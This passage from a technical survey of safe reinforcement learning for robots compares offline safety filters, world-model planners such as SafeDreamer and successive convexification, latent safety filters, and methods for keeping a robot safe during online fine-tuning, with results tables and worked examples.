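| FISOR | 95.8% | 52.3 |
| Imitation with V-OCBF | 98.3% | 54.9 |

Tayal and colleagues state that they used τ = 0.9 in their main experiments, but the 98.3% figure matches their result for τ = 0.99. The result for τ = 0.9 was 97.7%, still the best in the table. With τ = 0.5, which gives an ordinary average, it was 96.5%. The expectile loss therefore added less than two percentage points on this task, and most of the gain over plain imitation came from using a filter at all.

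On a task with a boat in a current, V-OCBF was safe in 97.6% of episodes, compared with 88.4% for the next best method and 54.1% for CPQ. V-OCBF also had the lowest violation rates on five simulated walking, running and swimming robots with speed limits. τ made a larger difference on these robots. For the one-legged Hopper, raising τ from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the reward from 97 to 770 with no violations. At 0.99, the reward dropped to 527 and there were some violations. Tayal and colleagues attribute the decline to randomness in the data.

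They prove that the system stays in the safe set from one step to the next if the barrier and its derivatives along the true motion are exact. They also test what happens when the dynamics model is inexact.

| Dynamics model used by the filter | Mean prediction error | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| True equations | 0 | 0.5% |
| Fully trained network | 0.015 | 1.7% |
| Half the training steps | 0.029 | 3.0% |
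| A quarter of the training steps | 0.045 | 3.7% |

The guarantee fails gradually. Most violations with the fully trained network disappeared when the filter used the true equations. The remaining 0.5% must have other causes, such as errors in the barrier.

The filter depends on the barrier's slope, which can be wrong even if the barrier's values are accurate everywhere. For example, a ripple that repeats every 0.01 m and changes B by at most 0.01 has a slope that reaches about 6.3, which is enough to reverse the direction of a correction. The definition of a barrier function also requires the slope to change continuously, but V-OCBF's networks are made of flat pieces joined at edges, where the slope jumps.

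### Monotone Viability Learning: safe sets without a discount

As the horizon grows, discounting can shrink safety values towards zero, where a small network error is enough to change the sign. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by learning a sequence of sets instead of a value. The set K₀ contains all states that break no limit. Each further set is

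K_k+1 = the states in K_k from which some action is certain to lead to a state in K_k

K_k therefore contains the states from which the agent can stay safe for k more steps. A car at 5 m/s and 5 m from the wall is in K₁, since braking takes it to 4 m/s with 1 m left. It is not in K₂, because it would then travel at least 3 m in the next second. The sets can only shrink as k grows, and Wang and Zhang prove that, under mild conditions, they shrink to exactly the states from which the agent can stay safe forever.

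To estimate K_k from data, their method, MoViL, gives each recorded step a label Y. The label is 1 if the step contained no violation and led to a state in the estimated K_k−1, and 0 otherwise. A network H_k then minimises

−[ τ Y log H_k(s) + (1 − τ)(1 − Y) log(1 − H_k(s)) ]

With τ = 0.995, positive labels count 199 times as much as negative ones. MoViL then uses separate recorded runs to correct for this weighting and estimate p, the share of recorded outcomes at state s that were safe in this sense. A state stays in the set if p is at least 0.1.

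A wrongly removed state never returns, and its removal can cause the removal of states that lead to it. MoViL therefore always keeps a recorded state if its run continued for at least k more steps without a violation. LMPC relies on the same kind of evidence, but its runs also had to reach the goal. The process stops when the set no longer changes much, which took 20 to 100 layers in the benchmark tests.

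Two more networks learn to predict the label from the state and the action together. They certify actions during deployment:

1. A separately trained policy proposes an action. It imitates the 20% of recorded runs with the highest reward among those whose cost was within the limit.
2. If both networks give the action a score of at least 0.99, the robot executes it.
3. Otherwise MoViL adds nine random variations of the action and executes whichever of the ten has the lowest predicted cost.

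The action in the last step doesn't have to pass certification and can even be the one that just failed it. The cost estimate also assumes that the robot will then behave as in the recordings.

Wang and Zhang tested the learned sets on a simulated car with three state variables, comparing them with the correct answer computed on a grid of 331,240 points. MoViL was more accurate overall, wrongly accepting 0.42% of unsafe states and wrongly rejecting 0.62% of safe ones. FISOR accepted no unsafe states but rejected 5.52% of safe ones.

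They then compared complete policies on 17 public tasks with a cost limit of 10 per episode. The table shows averages, with the cost as a fraction of the limit.

| Method | Reward, robot tasks | Cost, robot tasks | Reward, driving | Cost, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPQ | 0.33 | 3.10 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| FISOR | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| MoViL | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.03 |

MoViL met the limit on every task and had the lowest average cost of the seven methods compared. However, its formal objective is zero cost, and these averages correspond to a cost of 0.3 to 0.4 per episode.

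Much of the safety comes from certification. On the eight robot tasks, the proposing policy alone earned slightly more reward than MoViL, but its average cost was close to the limit. Always choosing the action with the lowest predicted cost reduced the reward substantially and was still less safe than MoViL. Dropping the rule that protects recorded safe runs increased the cost and lowered the reward. On three tasks, training the safety networks on a quarter of the data gave similar results, although the proposing policy learned from the full dataset.

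### A guarantee that tolerates some error

MoViL's main theorem about learning from data allows for errors in the estimate of p. Suppose no estimate is off by more than 0.05. Then every state without a safe continuation scores at most 0.05, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so MoViL removes it. MoViL keeps any region where at least 15% of the recorded actions in each state lead safely back into the region, because those states score at least 0.1.

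The error bound has to hold in every state and at every layer. The simulated car is deterministic, as the theorem requires, yet MoViL accepted some unsafe states. The bound therefore probably failed near the edge of the set, although small errors in the reference grid may have contributed. The theorem covers only the sets, not the networks that certify actions or the choice of a replacement action.

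Chance can also keep a dangerous state in the set. The robot in the earlier example, which slides towards an obstacle and escapes only one time in ten, has a p of 0.1, so its state stays in the set. The action networks can't correct this, because they learn that an action is safe if it leads into the set. The rule that protects recorded safe runs has the same weakness, because a lucky run counts as evidence like any other safe run.

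### Combining reward and safety in one value

All the methods above keep reward and safety in separate estimates and need a rule to combine them. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, build the safety value into the reward value. Leaving out disturbances, their equation is

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) min{ r, −h(s) } + γ min{ r + E[ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) ], −Q_h(s, a) }

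Here Q_h is the safety value of the current policy, which the agent learns at the same time but faster. The second minimum caps the value of an action at its safety margin, −Q_h. If an action would earn a reward of 50 but lead to a violation of size 2, its value is about −2, and the agent prefers a safe action worth 10. The full version also assumes that an adversary chooses the worst disturbance from a permitted set, so it accounts for some of the unlucky outcomes that FISOR averages out.

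The cap can also undervalue safe actions close to a limit. An action worth 50 with a safety margin of 5 would count as about 5. Rao and colleagues therefore multiply h by a large constant. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, their proof of optimal performance requires a constant of at least 101/m, where m is the smallest safety margin of the safe policies. If m were 0.01, the constant would have to be at least 10,100. They warn that such large values can make training unstable and recommend tuning the constant by trial and error.

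Rao and colleagues prove that, for a system with a finite table of states and actions, once the values select only safe actions, further learning does not undo this. The proof describes the average course of learning with very small steps. It also assumes that the safety critic already rates every action that could leave the safe region as clearly unsafe, which excludes the errors that would matter most. They say that the guarantee no longer holds strictly when neural networks replace the table.

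In tests with neural networks on 11 simulated robot tasks, the average cost per episode was at most 0.03 over 1,500 test episodes per task, and it was above zero on four tasks. The combined policy earned more reward than a separate safety filter on ten of the 11. On one version of Hopper, it earned 3,267 and the filter earned 1,170, though the filter had no violations there. These agents learned by acting in the simulator, and the costs were measured only for the finished policies. Applying the same equation to a fixed dataset would bring back the problem of unrecorded actions, because the maximum over a′ includes actions that are not in the dataset.

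## How planners enforce constraints inside learned world models

Most of the offline methods above check one action at a time, but a planner with a world model can check a whole sequence of actions before the robot moves. LS3 does this with compressed camera images. The check relies on a learned model and a learned terminal value, either of which can be wrong.

### How model error and value error combine

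Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, derive a limit on how much reward a planner can lose through both kinds of error. Let ε_v be the largest error of the value function in any state. Let ε_m be the largest error of the model, measured as the most by which it can misjudge the probability of any set of next states. If the search always finds the best plan of H steps, the loss compared with an optimal policy is at most

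2/(1 − γᴴ) × [ ε_m R (γ + 2γ² + … + (H − 1)γᴴ⁻¹) + ε_m V_max H γᴴ + ε_v γᴴ ]

R is the largest reward per step, and V_max is the largest output of the value function. Model errors build up during a plan, so after t steps the predicted state probabilities can be off by t times ε_m. The value error enters only at the end of the plan, where γᴴ discounts it. The factor in front accounts for the total loss over successive plans.

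The table gives the bound for γ = 0.99, R = 1, V_max = 10, ε_v = 0.1 and ε_m = 0.001.

| Horizon H | Loss from value error | Loss from model error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.8 | 2.0 | 21.8 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| 15 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| 50 | 0.3 | 6.0 | 6.3 |

The total is lowest at 15 steps. With a model error ten times larger, the best horizon drops to five steps, but the bound there is 27. That is more than the best possible return of about 10, so the bound gives no information.

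The trade-off also depends on V_max. If V_max were 100, the most an agent could collect with a reward of 1 at every step, the loss from model error would be 19.8 at every horizon. A longer plan accumulates more error, but the agent makes fewer plans, because the proof assumes that it carries out all H actions before planning again. At this V_max the two effects cancel exactly, and the bound always favours a longer horizon. The proof does not cover replanning after every action, which real planners usually do.

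Sikchi and colleagues conclude that planning ahead helps when errors in the value estimates are larger than errors in the model, which they expect when data are scarce. Their bound covers only reward, but a planner that estimates future safety costs is subject to the same two sources of error.

### LOOP and its safety constraint

LOOP, the method in the same paper, learns its terminal value with soft actor-critic and its dynamics with five probabilistic networks. Soft actor-critic estimates the value of its own policy network, but the planner chooses the robot's actions. This mismatch can destabilise learning, so LOOP mixes the policy's actions into the planner's starting distribution and keeps the search close to that distribution.

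The safety-constrained variant, safeLOOP, simulates each of 100 action sequences four times with each of five networks. A sequence's cost is the highest total cost among its 20 simulations. If enough sequences stay within the cost limit, the planner discards the others and averages the rest, giving more weight to those with higher predicted reward. If too few pass, it ignores reward and averages all 100, giving more weight to those with lower cost. It repeats this for eight rounds.

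The limit applies only to costs within the eight-step horizon, because the terminal value estimates reward alone. SafeLOOP could therefore accept a plan that ends just before an unavoidable crash, as when the car accelerates towards the wall. In the Safety Gym navigation tests, each action lasted five simulator steps, so a plan covered 40 simulator steps. That was probably long enough to avoid most such cases.

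In those tests, Sikchi and colleagues found that safeLOOP earned more reward than CPO and two other model-free methods, with far less data. Its average cost fell below 10 per episode, compared with the benchmark's usual limit of 25. In a simulated driving task, a toy car had to follow a circle of radius 1 m without leaving a circle of radius 1.2 m. SafeLOOP had the fewest violations during training and learned to drift. A version without the terminal value never learned to, because the benefit of drifting lay beyond its planning horizon.

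### How SafeDreamer ranks action sequences

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) adds a critic for safety costs so that the planner can also account for violations after the plan ends. Its world model compresses each observation into a latent state and keeps a memory of earlier ones. From these it predicts the next latent state, the reward and the cost. One critic estimates future reward, and another estimates future cost.

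The planner computes the long-term cost C of a sequence backwards from its last state, where C equals the cost critic's estimate V_c. At each earlier step,

C(s_t) = c(s_t) + γ [ (1 − λ) V_c(s_t+1) + λ C(s_t+1) ]

With λ = 1, the planner adds up the model's predicted costs and uses the critic only at the end. With λ = 0, it relies on the critic after a single step. The setting of λ therefore determines whether model errors or critic errors matter more.

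SafeDreamer decides whether a sequence is safe from a second estimate that does not involve the critic. It multiplies the average predicted cost per planned step by the length of an episode. For example, if a plan has 15 steps and an episode has 1,000, a single predicted unsafe step with a cost of 1 gives an estimate of about 67 for the episode, which exceeds a limit of 25.

The planner draws some action sequences from a Gaussian and others from a policy trained only for reward, then counts how many satisfy the safety constraint. If the count reaches a set minimum, it discards the sequences that failed and ranks the rest by predicted reward. Otherwise, it keeps all of them and ranks them by cost, lowest first. It then fits the next round's Gaussian to the top-ranked sequences, as in the ordinary cross-entropy method.

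For example, suppose the limit is 5 and four sequences have these predictions:

| Sequence | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 30 |
| B | 7 | 12 |
| C | 5 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 0 |

C and D pass. If the planner requires two safe sequences, C ranks first. If it requires three, it ranks all four by cost, and D ranks first. A variant called OSRP-Lag ranks the safe sequences by reward minus a weighted long-term cost. With a weight of 1 and the table's costs used as long-term costs, C would score 1 and D 2, so D would again rank first.

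After the last round, the planner draws a new sequence from the final Gaussian and executes its first action. It does not check this new sequence against the limit, so the robot can take an action that was not part of any safe plan.

Planning at every step is slow, so Huang and colleagues also trained a policy on simulated 15-step runs inside the world model, using a Lagrange multiplier to limit the cost. After two million training steps, this policy earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier world-model method, on five camera-based navigation tasks, with 94.3% less cost. This comparison does not cover the agents' behaviour during training.

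The online planner earned more reward than the trained policy among moving obstacles, possibly because it could predict their movements. The trained policy did better in a pushing task that required a precise manoeuvre, which the planner rarely found. Huang and colleagues also tested a planner with a perfect simulator but no cost critic to estimate costs after the end of the plan. It struggled to stay safe among the moving obstacles, so the perfect simulator did not make up for the missing critic.

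### Successive convexification

Sampling planners such as safeLOOP and SafeDreamer use the constraint only to filter or rank action sequences they have already drawn. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) instead uses the slope of the constraint to work out how to change a plan. Younger's world model is trained on a fixed dataset and describes each observation with 32 latent numbers.

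A further network g estimates the distance from a latent state z to the nearest violation, in metres. The user chooses a margin ε, and the barrier is h(z) = g(z) − ε. Every planned step must satisfy

h(z_k+1) ≥ 0.95 h(z_k)

This is the barrier condition from PECTS, applied in latent space. With a margin of 0.2 m, a robot 0.7 m from an obstacle has h = 0.5 and may move at most 2.5 cm closer in one step. At 0.3 m, it may move only 0.5 cm closer. Training g requires distance measurements in the observations, which here come from a simulated laser scanner.

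The planner maximises predicted reward plus a terminal value, subject to this condition. Because the dynamics, reward, value and barrier are all neural networks, the problem is not convex. Successive convex programming (SCP) replaces it with a series of convex problems:

1. The planner starts from a reference plan, which consists of a sequence of actions and the latent states that the model predicts for them.
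2. It replaces each network with its tangent at the reference plan. The next state, for example, becomes Az + Bu + r, where u is the action and A and B contain slopes.
3. It solves the resulting quadratic programme. The solution may break the simplified dynamics or the barrier condition for a large penalty, so the programme always has a solution. A further penalty, w times the squared distance from the reference plan, keeps the solution where the tangents are accurate.
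4. It runs the new actions through the original networks and divides the actual improvement by the improvement that the tangents predicted. If the ratio is below 0.25, it rejects the new plan and doubles w. Otherwise the new plan becomes the reference, and if the ratio is above 0.75, w is halved.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the plan hardly changes, or for at most 40 iterations.

Suppose the tangents predict an improvement of 2.0. If the improvement computed by the networks is 1.2, the ratio is 0.6 and the planner accepts the plan. If it is only 0.3, the ratio is 0.15 and the planner tries again closer to the reference.

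Tangents are useful only if the networks curve gently, so Younger uses smooth activation functions and limits the size of the weights. For a typical network in the experiments, the tangent error is at most 52 times the squared length of the step. That limit is 0.52 for a step of length 0.1 and 0.0052 for a step of length 0.01.

The method improves a plan only locally, so the result depends on the starting plan. One version starts from the previous plan. Another also runs a small sampling planner, MPPI, which averages sampled action sequences and gives more weight to the better ones. It then starts from either the previous plan or MPPI's plan, whichever scores higher.

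### How it compares with sampling planners

Younger tested the planners on two simulated navigation tasks in which an episode ends at the first violation. The sampling planners, MPPI and the cross-entropy method, used the same world model and about the same computing time. This let them sample 65,536 sequences per round, 128 times as many as the small planner that provided SCP's starting plan.

In the main comparison, with a ten-step horizon, SCP with a sampled start violated constraints in 21% of episodes, compared with 25% for each sampling planner. The difference was not statistically significant, and it almost vanished when Younger included world models trained with other weight limits. Without a sampled start, SCP violated constraints in 58% of episodes, so it still needed sampling to find a good starting point.

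Younger measures return instead of a success rate. The return is 1 point for each goal reached plus the reduction in distance to the goal. At 10 steps, SCP with a sampled start earned 0.18 more than the cross-entropy method and about as much as MPPI. It earned 0.93 more than the cross-entropy method and 0.65 more than MPPI at 20 steps, and 0.98 and 1.13 more at 30 steps. However, with only 512 sequences per round, the sampling planners earned about as much as SCP at 20 steps and needed far less time.

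SCP took 0.4 to 0.7 seconds to choose an action with a ten-step horizon, and 2.2 to 3.6 seconds with the longer horizons. A sampling planner with 512 sequences took 0.03 seconds at ten steps. At these speeds, SCP is too slow for a robot that must react several times a second.

A larger safety margin did not always help. In the simpler task, raising the margin from 0 to 0.5 m reduced the violation rate from 57% to 7%. In the more crowded task, the rate fell from 37% to 13% at a margin of 0.1 or 0.2 m, then rose to 43% at 0.5 m. At that margin, SCP could not repair its plan in 26% of steps, and the final plan still broke the barrier condition.

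The learned barrier did give reliable warnings. With margins of at least 0.1 m, 3% of the plans that broke the barrier condition were followed by a violation within ten steps, compared with 0.04% of those that met it. Between 93% and 98% of each planner's violations came after such a warning. The planners had no fallback and carried out the flawed plan anyway.

### Latent safety filters

A latent safety filter combines a warning with a policy trained to respond to it. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy developed the method in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* to help robots avoid failures that are easy to see but hard to describe in equations, such as spilling the contents of a bag.

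They train a world model on recorded runs, then a classifier that recognises failures from latent states. Next, they learn worst-case safety values by applying the discounted equation from the previous section to imagined runs. Each imagined run starts from a recorded observation and lasts only 25 steps in their car experiment, which limits how far it can drift from the data. The same process trains a safety policy to keep the robot out of failure states. This training requires no further real failures.

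When the robot acts, the world model predicts the latent state that the proposed action would lead to. If that state's safety margin, the negative of its worst-case value, is at or below a threshold, the safety policy takes over. Unlike LS3's safe set, this filter does not depend on the task, so one filter can protect different policies or a human operator.

For a simulated car that steers around an obstacle, Nakamura and colleagues could compute on a grid which states were safe. Their filter wrongly classed only 0.3% of all states as safe. From 250 difficult but recoverable starts, its safety policy avoided the obstacle 240 times, compared with 246 for a policy that knew the car's true state. When they trained a world model on data without right turns, the filter classed states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a crash.

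In a second simulation, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. The table shows the results over 50 runs.

| Method | Success | Violation | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The stricter SQRL critic, trained in the same world model, was almost as safe as the latent filter but rarely let the robot finish. In one recorded failure, the worst-case value became unsafe at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. The failure classifier detected the failure only at step 28, after the blocks had fallen.

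The physical test used a robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The training data contained 1,000 runs with random actions, 150 successful lifts and 150 lifts with spills. A policy that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled in four of 15, losing a single sweet in three of those. The filter did not hinder a better policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without it.

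The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a different background, but it failed to prevent spills from M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder recognised the M&M's bags as similar objects, while the dynamics model had no data on how they move.

*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies the approach to a walking Unitree G1 humanoid robot that uses camera images to avoid obstacles. The filter runs on an external graphics processor.

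### Treating unfamiliar transitions as failures

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show how a world model can make a dangerous action look safe. They trained one on images of a car but included no runs in which the car entered a certain forbidden area. When the model simulated the car driving into that area, the car jumped to a safe place in the next predicted image. A safety filter trained on such predictions would learn that the area is harmless.

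The imagined state after the jump looks familiar, so a test of that state alone can miss the problem. UNISafe instead tests the transition (the latent state and action together). An ensemble of five or ten networks predicts the next latent state, each as a Gaussian distribution. The uncertainty u is the entropy (spread) of the combined predictions minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is large only when the networks disagree, not when they agree that the outcome is random.

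The threshold e comes from recorded runs that were not used for training. UNISafe finds a high uncertainty level for each run, one that only a small share of its steps exceed, and sets e so that most runs stay below it. The failure signal h then becomes

h_new = max{ h, κ (u − e) }

where κ is a positive constant. An unfamiliar transition now counts as a violation. Because the worst-case equation carries violations back to earlier states, the safety policy also learns to avoid states that lead unavoidably to unfamiliar ones.

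In a car test with no failures in the data, UNISafe detected 95% of the unsafe states, compared with 56% for a method based only on how familiar the predicted latent state was. Raising UNISafe's threshold by 0.3 cut its detection rate to 43%, so the threshold needs to be calibrated carefully.

Seo and colleagues then ran 1,000 simulated trials in which a robot had to pull the middle block from a stack of three. The robot failed in 41% of trials without a filter, 30% with the original latent filter, and 20% with UNISafe. UNISafe also had the highest success rate, at 72%, although it left 8% of trials unfinished. A version that did not separate randomness from lack of knowledge failed slightly less often, in 18% of trials, but left 28% unfinished.

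Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a physical robot that took blocks from a Jenga tower. They replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had brought the tower down, and it fell less often with UNISafe than with the original filter. A person could steer the robot freely while moving it carefully, but UNISafe intervened when the movements became erratic.

### How a planner exploits model errors

A planner compares many plans and picks one that looks both safe and rewarding, so it tends to find the model's mistakes. A more thorough search can therefore make the robot less safe. Suppose the planner samples 1,000 plans, of which 900 take a shortcut through an obstacle and 100 go around it. If the model wrongly predicts a safe passage for 1% of the shortcuts, about nine of them pass the safety check, and the planner picks one of those nine because shortcuts have the highest predicted reward.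 If it sampled only ten plans, nine of them shortcuts, the chance that any shortcut would pass would be about 9%.

Younger's results contain a possible example. At a 20-step horizon, giving the cross-entropy method 186 times as many sequences reduced its average return from 2.58 to about 1.4. MPPI's return fell from 2.07 to about 1.7. The effect was mixed at other horizons, and each figure comes from only 30 episodes. Younger also checked whether SCP exploits errors in predicted reward more than sampling does, because SCP follows the model's gradients directly. All the planners overestimated their return by about 2 points at ten steps, and there was no sign that SCP with a sampled start overestimated more.

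An ensemble helps if its networks make different mistakes. If five networks each misjudge 1% of the shortcuts independently, the chance that all five misjudge a given shortcut is one in ten billion. If they share half of their mistakes, about 0.5% of the shortcuts still pass all five. That leaves four or five of the 900, and the planner needs to find only one of them to violate the constraint.

Planners can also subtract a penalty from the predicted reward when the models in an ensemble disagree. For offline learning, LOOP scores a plan by the ensemble's average predicted return minus a multiple of the standard deviation of those predictions. The best setting included a penalty in 19 of 24 combinations of dataset and learning method. In one case, the score rose from 98.9 to 114.3. But Sikchi and colleagues chose the size of the penalty by its results, which favours the penalised version.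 The tests measured reward rather than constraint violations.

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows that an ensemble's disagreement can stay low when its predictions are wrong. Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The camera images and actions still looked familiar, so disagreement stayed low despite the wrong predictions. In their example run, both the original latent filter and UNISafe let the car hit an obstacle.

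Cao and Bansal's filter compares each predicted latent state with the state that the encoder infers from the next real image. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, then searches within that radius for the state with the worst safety value. When the car enters the slippery area, the errors grow, the radius expands and the safety policy takes over earlier. They report significantly fewer failures than with earlier latent filters, in simulation and on hardware. Because the filter can react only after it observes a prediction error, it starts each run with the largest permitted radius. Its guarantee limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius but does not limit how often the robot fails.

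Some errors cannot be detected from the latent state. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that the encoder can give a safe state and an unsafe one the same latent representation, so the filter has to make the same decision for both. An ensemble of any size that receives only this representation cannot tell them apart either.

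## How recent methods stay safe when online learning begins

When a policy trained on recorded data starts learning online, a safety critic trained on the same data can fail by missing new dangers or by rating everything unfamiliar as dangerous.

### How a safety estimate goes out of date

A safety critic estimates the risk of an action under the policy that acts afterwards. In the earlier example of a robot near the edge of a table, suppose the offline policy always turns back at the edge. The careful move towards the edge then has a risk of 0, which the critic predicts correctly. If online updates change the policy so that it drives over the edge one time in ten, the careful move should score 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081 with γ = 0.9, but the critic still predicts 0.

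If the recordings include falls from the edge, the critic already assigns a score of 0.9 to driving on, and retraining it with the new policy's actions corrects the error in the earlier score without another accident. If the recordings include no such falls, the critic has no examples to learn from, and any error in its score for driving on may last until the robot falls. Recovery RL's results fit this explanation, since leaving out the recorded failures did far more harm than stopping the critic's online updates.

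*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) relies entirely on recorded failures for safety. It trains a task policy on successful demonstrations, a recovery policy on demonstrations of escapes from near-failures, and a world model on both successes and failures. During online learning, the world model simulates the task policy a few steps ahead and adds up the predicted violations, with later ones discounted. If the total exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. Only the task policy keeps learning, because failure data are too scarce to fine-tune the recovery policy.

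Li and colleagues trained a robot arm in this way on three tasks, including pushing fragile objects past walls and around a moving obstacle. Their method reduced failures requiring human intervention by an average of 73.1% during online training and raised performance by 11.3%. However, the frozen world model can't learn about dangers that only the improved policy reaches.

The definition of a violation may need updating too. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learns a cost model from offline data, then fine-tunes it on a small batch of the current policy's trajectories that people have labelled. This corrects the model for new behaviour, but only after the agent has acted.

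### When caution from the offline phase persists

In *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that starting online learning from pretrained networks did worse than starting from random ones on a simulated task with a cost limit of 20. They trained a policy and critics offline with CPQ, then continued online with soft actor-critic and a Lagrange multiplier. The policy's cost stayed far below the limit for a long time, while its reward stayed low.

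Much of this inertia comes from the cost critic. CPQ is designed to raise the predicted cost of unfamiliar actions, and most actions in the dataset have zero cost. The critic therefore predicts near-zero cost for familiar actions and high cost for unfamiliar ones, which discourages the policy from choosing actions outside the dataset.

The proposed remedy, Marvel, retrains the critics on the same recordings before online learning starts. It leaves the offline policy π₀ unchanged and drops the penalty on unfamiliar actions:

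target for Q_c(s, a) = c + γ E[ Q_c(s′, a′) − α log π₀(a′ | s′) ]

The logarithm raises the estimate where the policy spreads its probability over many actions. The reward critic has a similar target with a larger α, which encourages exploration. Chen and colleagues prove that K rounds of this training shrink the critic's original error by a factor of γᴷ. With γ = 0.99, 500 rounds leave less than 1% of it. A further error remains, and it grows with the mismatch between the policy's behaviour and the recorded behaviour.

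The retrained critics tended to be too optimistic about unfamiliar actions. Chen and colleagues consider this useful early in online learning because it encourages exploration, but on a physical robot, an optimistic cost estimate could also cause a collision. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) also drops its offline penalty when online learning begins, because keeping it may hinder adaptation, but that work concerns robustness rather than safety constraints.

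### Why training oscillates around the limit

Even with accurate critics, a Lagrange multiplier can make a policy alternate between safe and unsafe behaviour. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and each update changes the multiplier λ as follows:

λ_new = λ + 0.01 × (cost − 25)

A robot can walk slowly at a cost of 5 per episode or fast at a cost of 100, and walking fast is the better choice whenever λ is below 0.5. Starting from λ = 1, three slow rounds lower λ to 0.4. The robot then walks fast, which raises λ to 1.15. Four slow rounds lower it to 0.35, and the robot walks fast again. In the long run, the average cost equals the limit of 25, but about one policy in five has a cost of 100, four times the limit.

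Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, identify this falling multiplier as one likely cause of oscillation in off-policy safe learning. They also suggest that critics trained mainly on unsafe behaviour may be unreliable when the policy first becomes safe. Setting the initial value of λ after offline training is also difficult, because the offline method does not supply one that suits its policy. Marvel adjusts λ with a controller that responds quickly to cost violations, rather than trying to find the right initial value.

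SGPC adds a second multiplier that does not fall. For each action a in a training batch, it samples small changes Δ and picks the one that minimises

0.1 ‖Δ‖₁ + max( 0, Q_c(s, a + Δ) − g − d )

Here d is the cost limit and g corrects for the critic's average error. One candidate is always Δ = 0, so SGPC leaves an action unchanged if the critic already predicts a cost within the limit. Otherwise, training pulls the policy towards a + Δ with strength μ. The multiplier μ grows whenever SGPC finds a safer action nearby and stays constant the rest of the time, so the pull returns at full strength if the policy becomes unsafe again.

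Liu and colleagues tested five trained policies per method for 100 episodes each. In the walking and hopping tasks, the cost is the number of time steps spent above a speed limit.

| Task and cost limit | Reward without SGPC | Cost without SGPC | Reward with SGPC | Cost with SGPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking, 25 | 921 | 27.1 | 2,831 | 1.5 |
| Navigation with a point robot, 25 | 20.6 | 21.3 | 25.6 | 12.6 |
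| One-legged hopping, 5 | 966 | 390.2 | 1,059 | 0.5 |

The first two rows use soft actor-critic and the last uses TD3, another off-policy method. SGPC had lower costs in all three comparisons, but the results depended on its settings. On the hopping task with a cost limit of 25, soft actor-critic with SGPC had an average cost of 4.0 using 16 candidate changes and 41.9 using 64. Searching more candidates can lead to actions whose cost the critic underestimates. But costs fell again with 1,024 candidates, so the increase may also be partly due to chance.

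SGPC changes only how the policy is trained. It does not filter the actions the robot executes, so it can't stop a dangerous action in the first online episode, though it can reduce repeated violations later in training.

### Three ways to choose what the robot executes

Safe-Support Q-Learning lets only a trusted policy act during training. SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, lets a new policy act until a cautious one has to take over. The receding-horizon safety critic corrects individual actions. The methods differ in what they require at the start and what they guarantee.

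| | Safe-Support Q-Learning | SOOPER | Receding-horizon critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be safe at the start | The policy that collects all the data | A cautious policy that can take over | Nothing, because training takes place in simulation |
| What changes during online learning | The value function | The world model, the cost estimate and the new policy | The critic and the policy |
| Guarantee during training | Safety is an assumption about the trusted policy | Expected discounted cost stays within the limit in every episode, with high probability | None |
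| Guarantee for the final policy | None on violations | The same cost limit, while the cautious policy remains available | None |

### Safe-Support Q-Learning: learning from a trusted policy

Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, aim to train an agent without it ever visiting an unsafe state. They assume access to a behaviour policy that stays within the safe set. This policy must vary its actions enough to provide useful data, but it need not be good at the task. An engineer can write it by hand, train a network to imitate an existing controller, or train one on recordings without violations.

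During training, the behaviour policy chooses every action. The agent learns a value function from the results, using the target

target for Q(s, a) = r + γλ ln Σ π_b(a′ | s′) exp( Q(s′, a′) / λ )

The sum covers all possible next actions, and π_b is the behaviour policy's probability of each one. (Here λ is a fixed setting, not a Lagrange multiplier.) An action that the behaviour policy rarely takes contributes little to the target, even if its estimated value is high. After this stage, the agent derives its own policy:

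π(a | s) ∝ π_b(a | s) exp( Q(s, a) / λ )

Suppose the behaviour policy steers left 90% of the time and right 10%, and the learned values are 1 for left and 2 for right. The new policy steers right 23% of the time with λ = 1 and 94% of the time with λ = 0.2. A smaller λ therefore allows more improvement but moves the policy further from the trusted behaviour policy.

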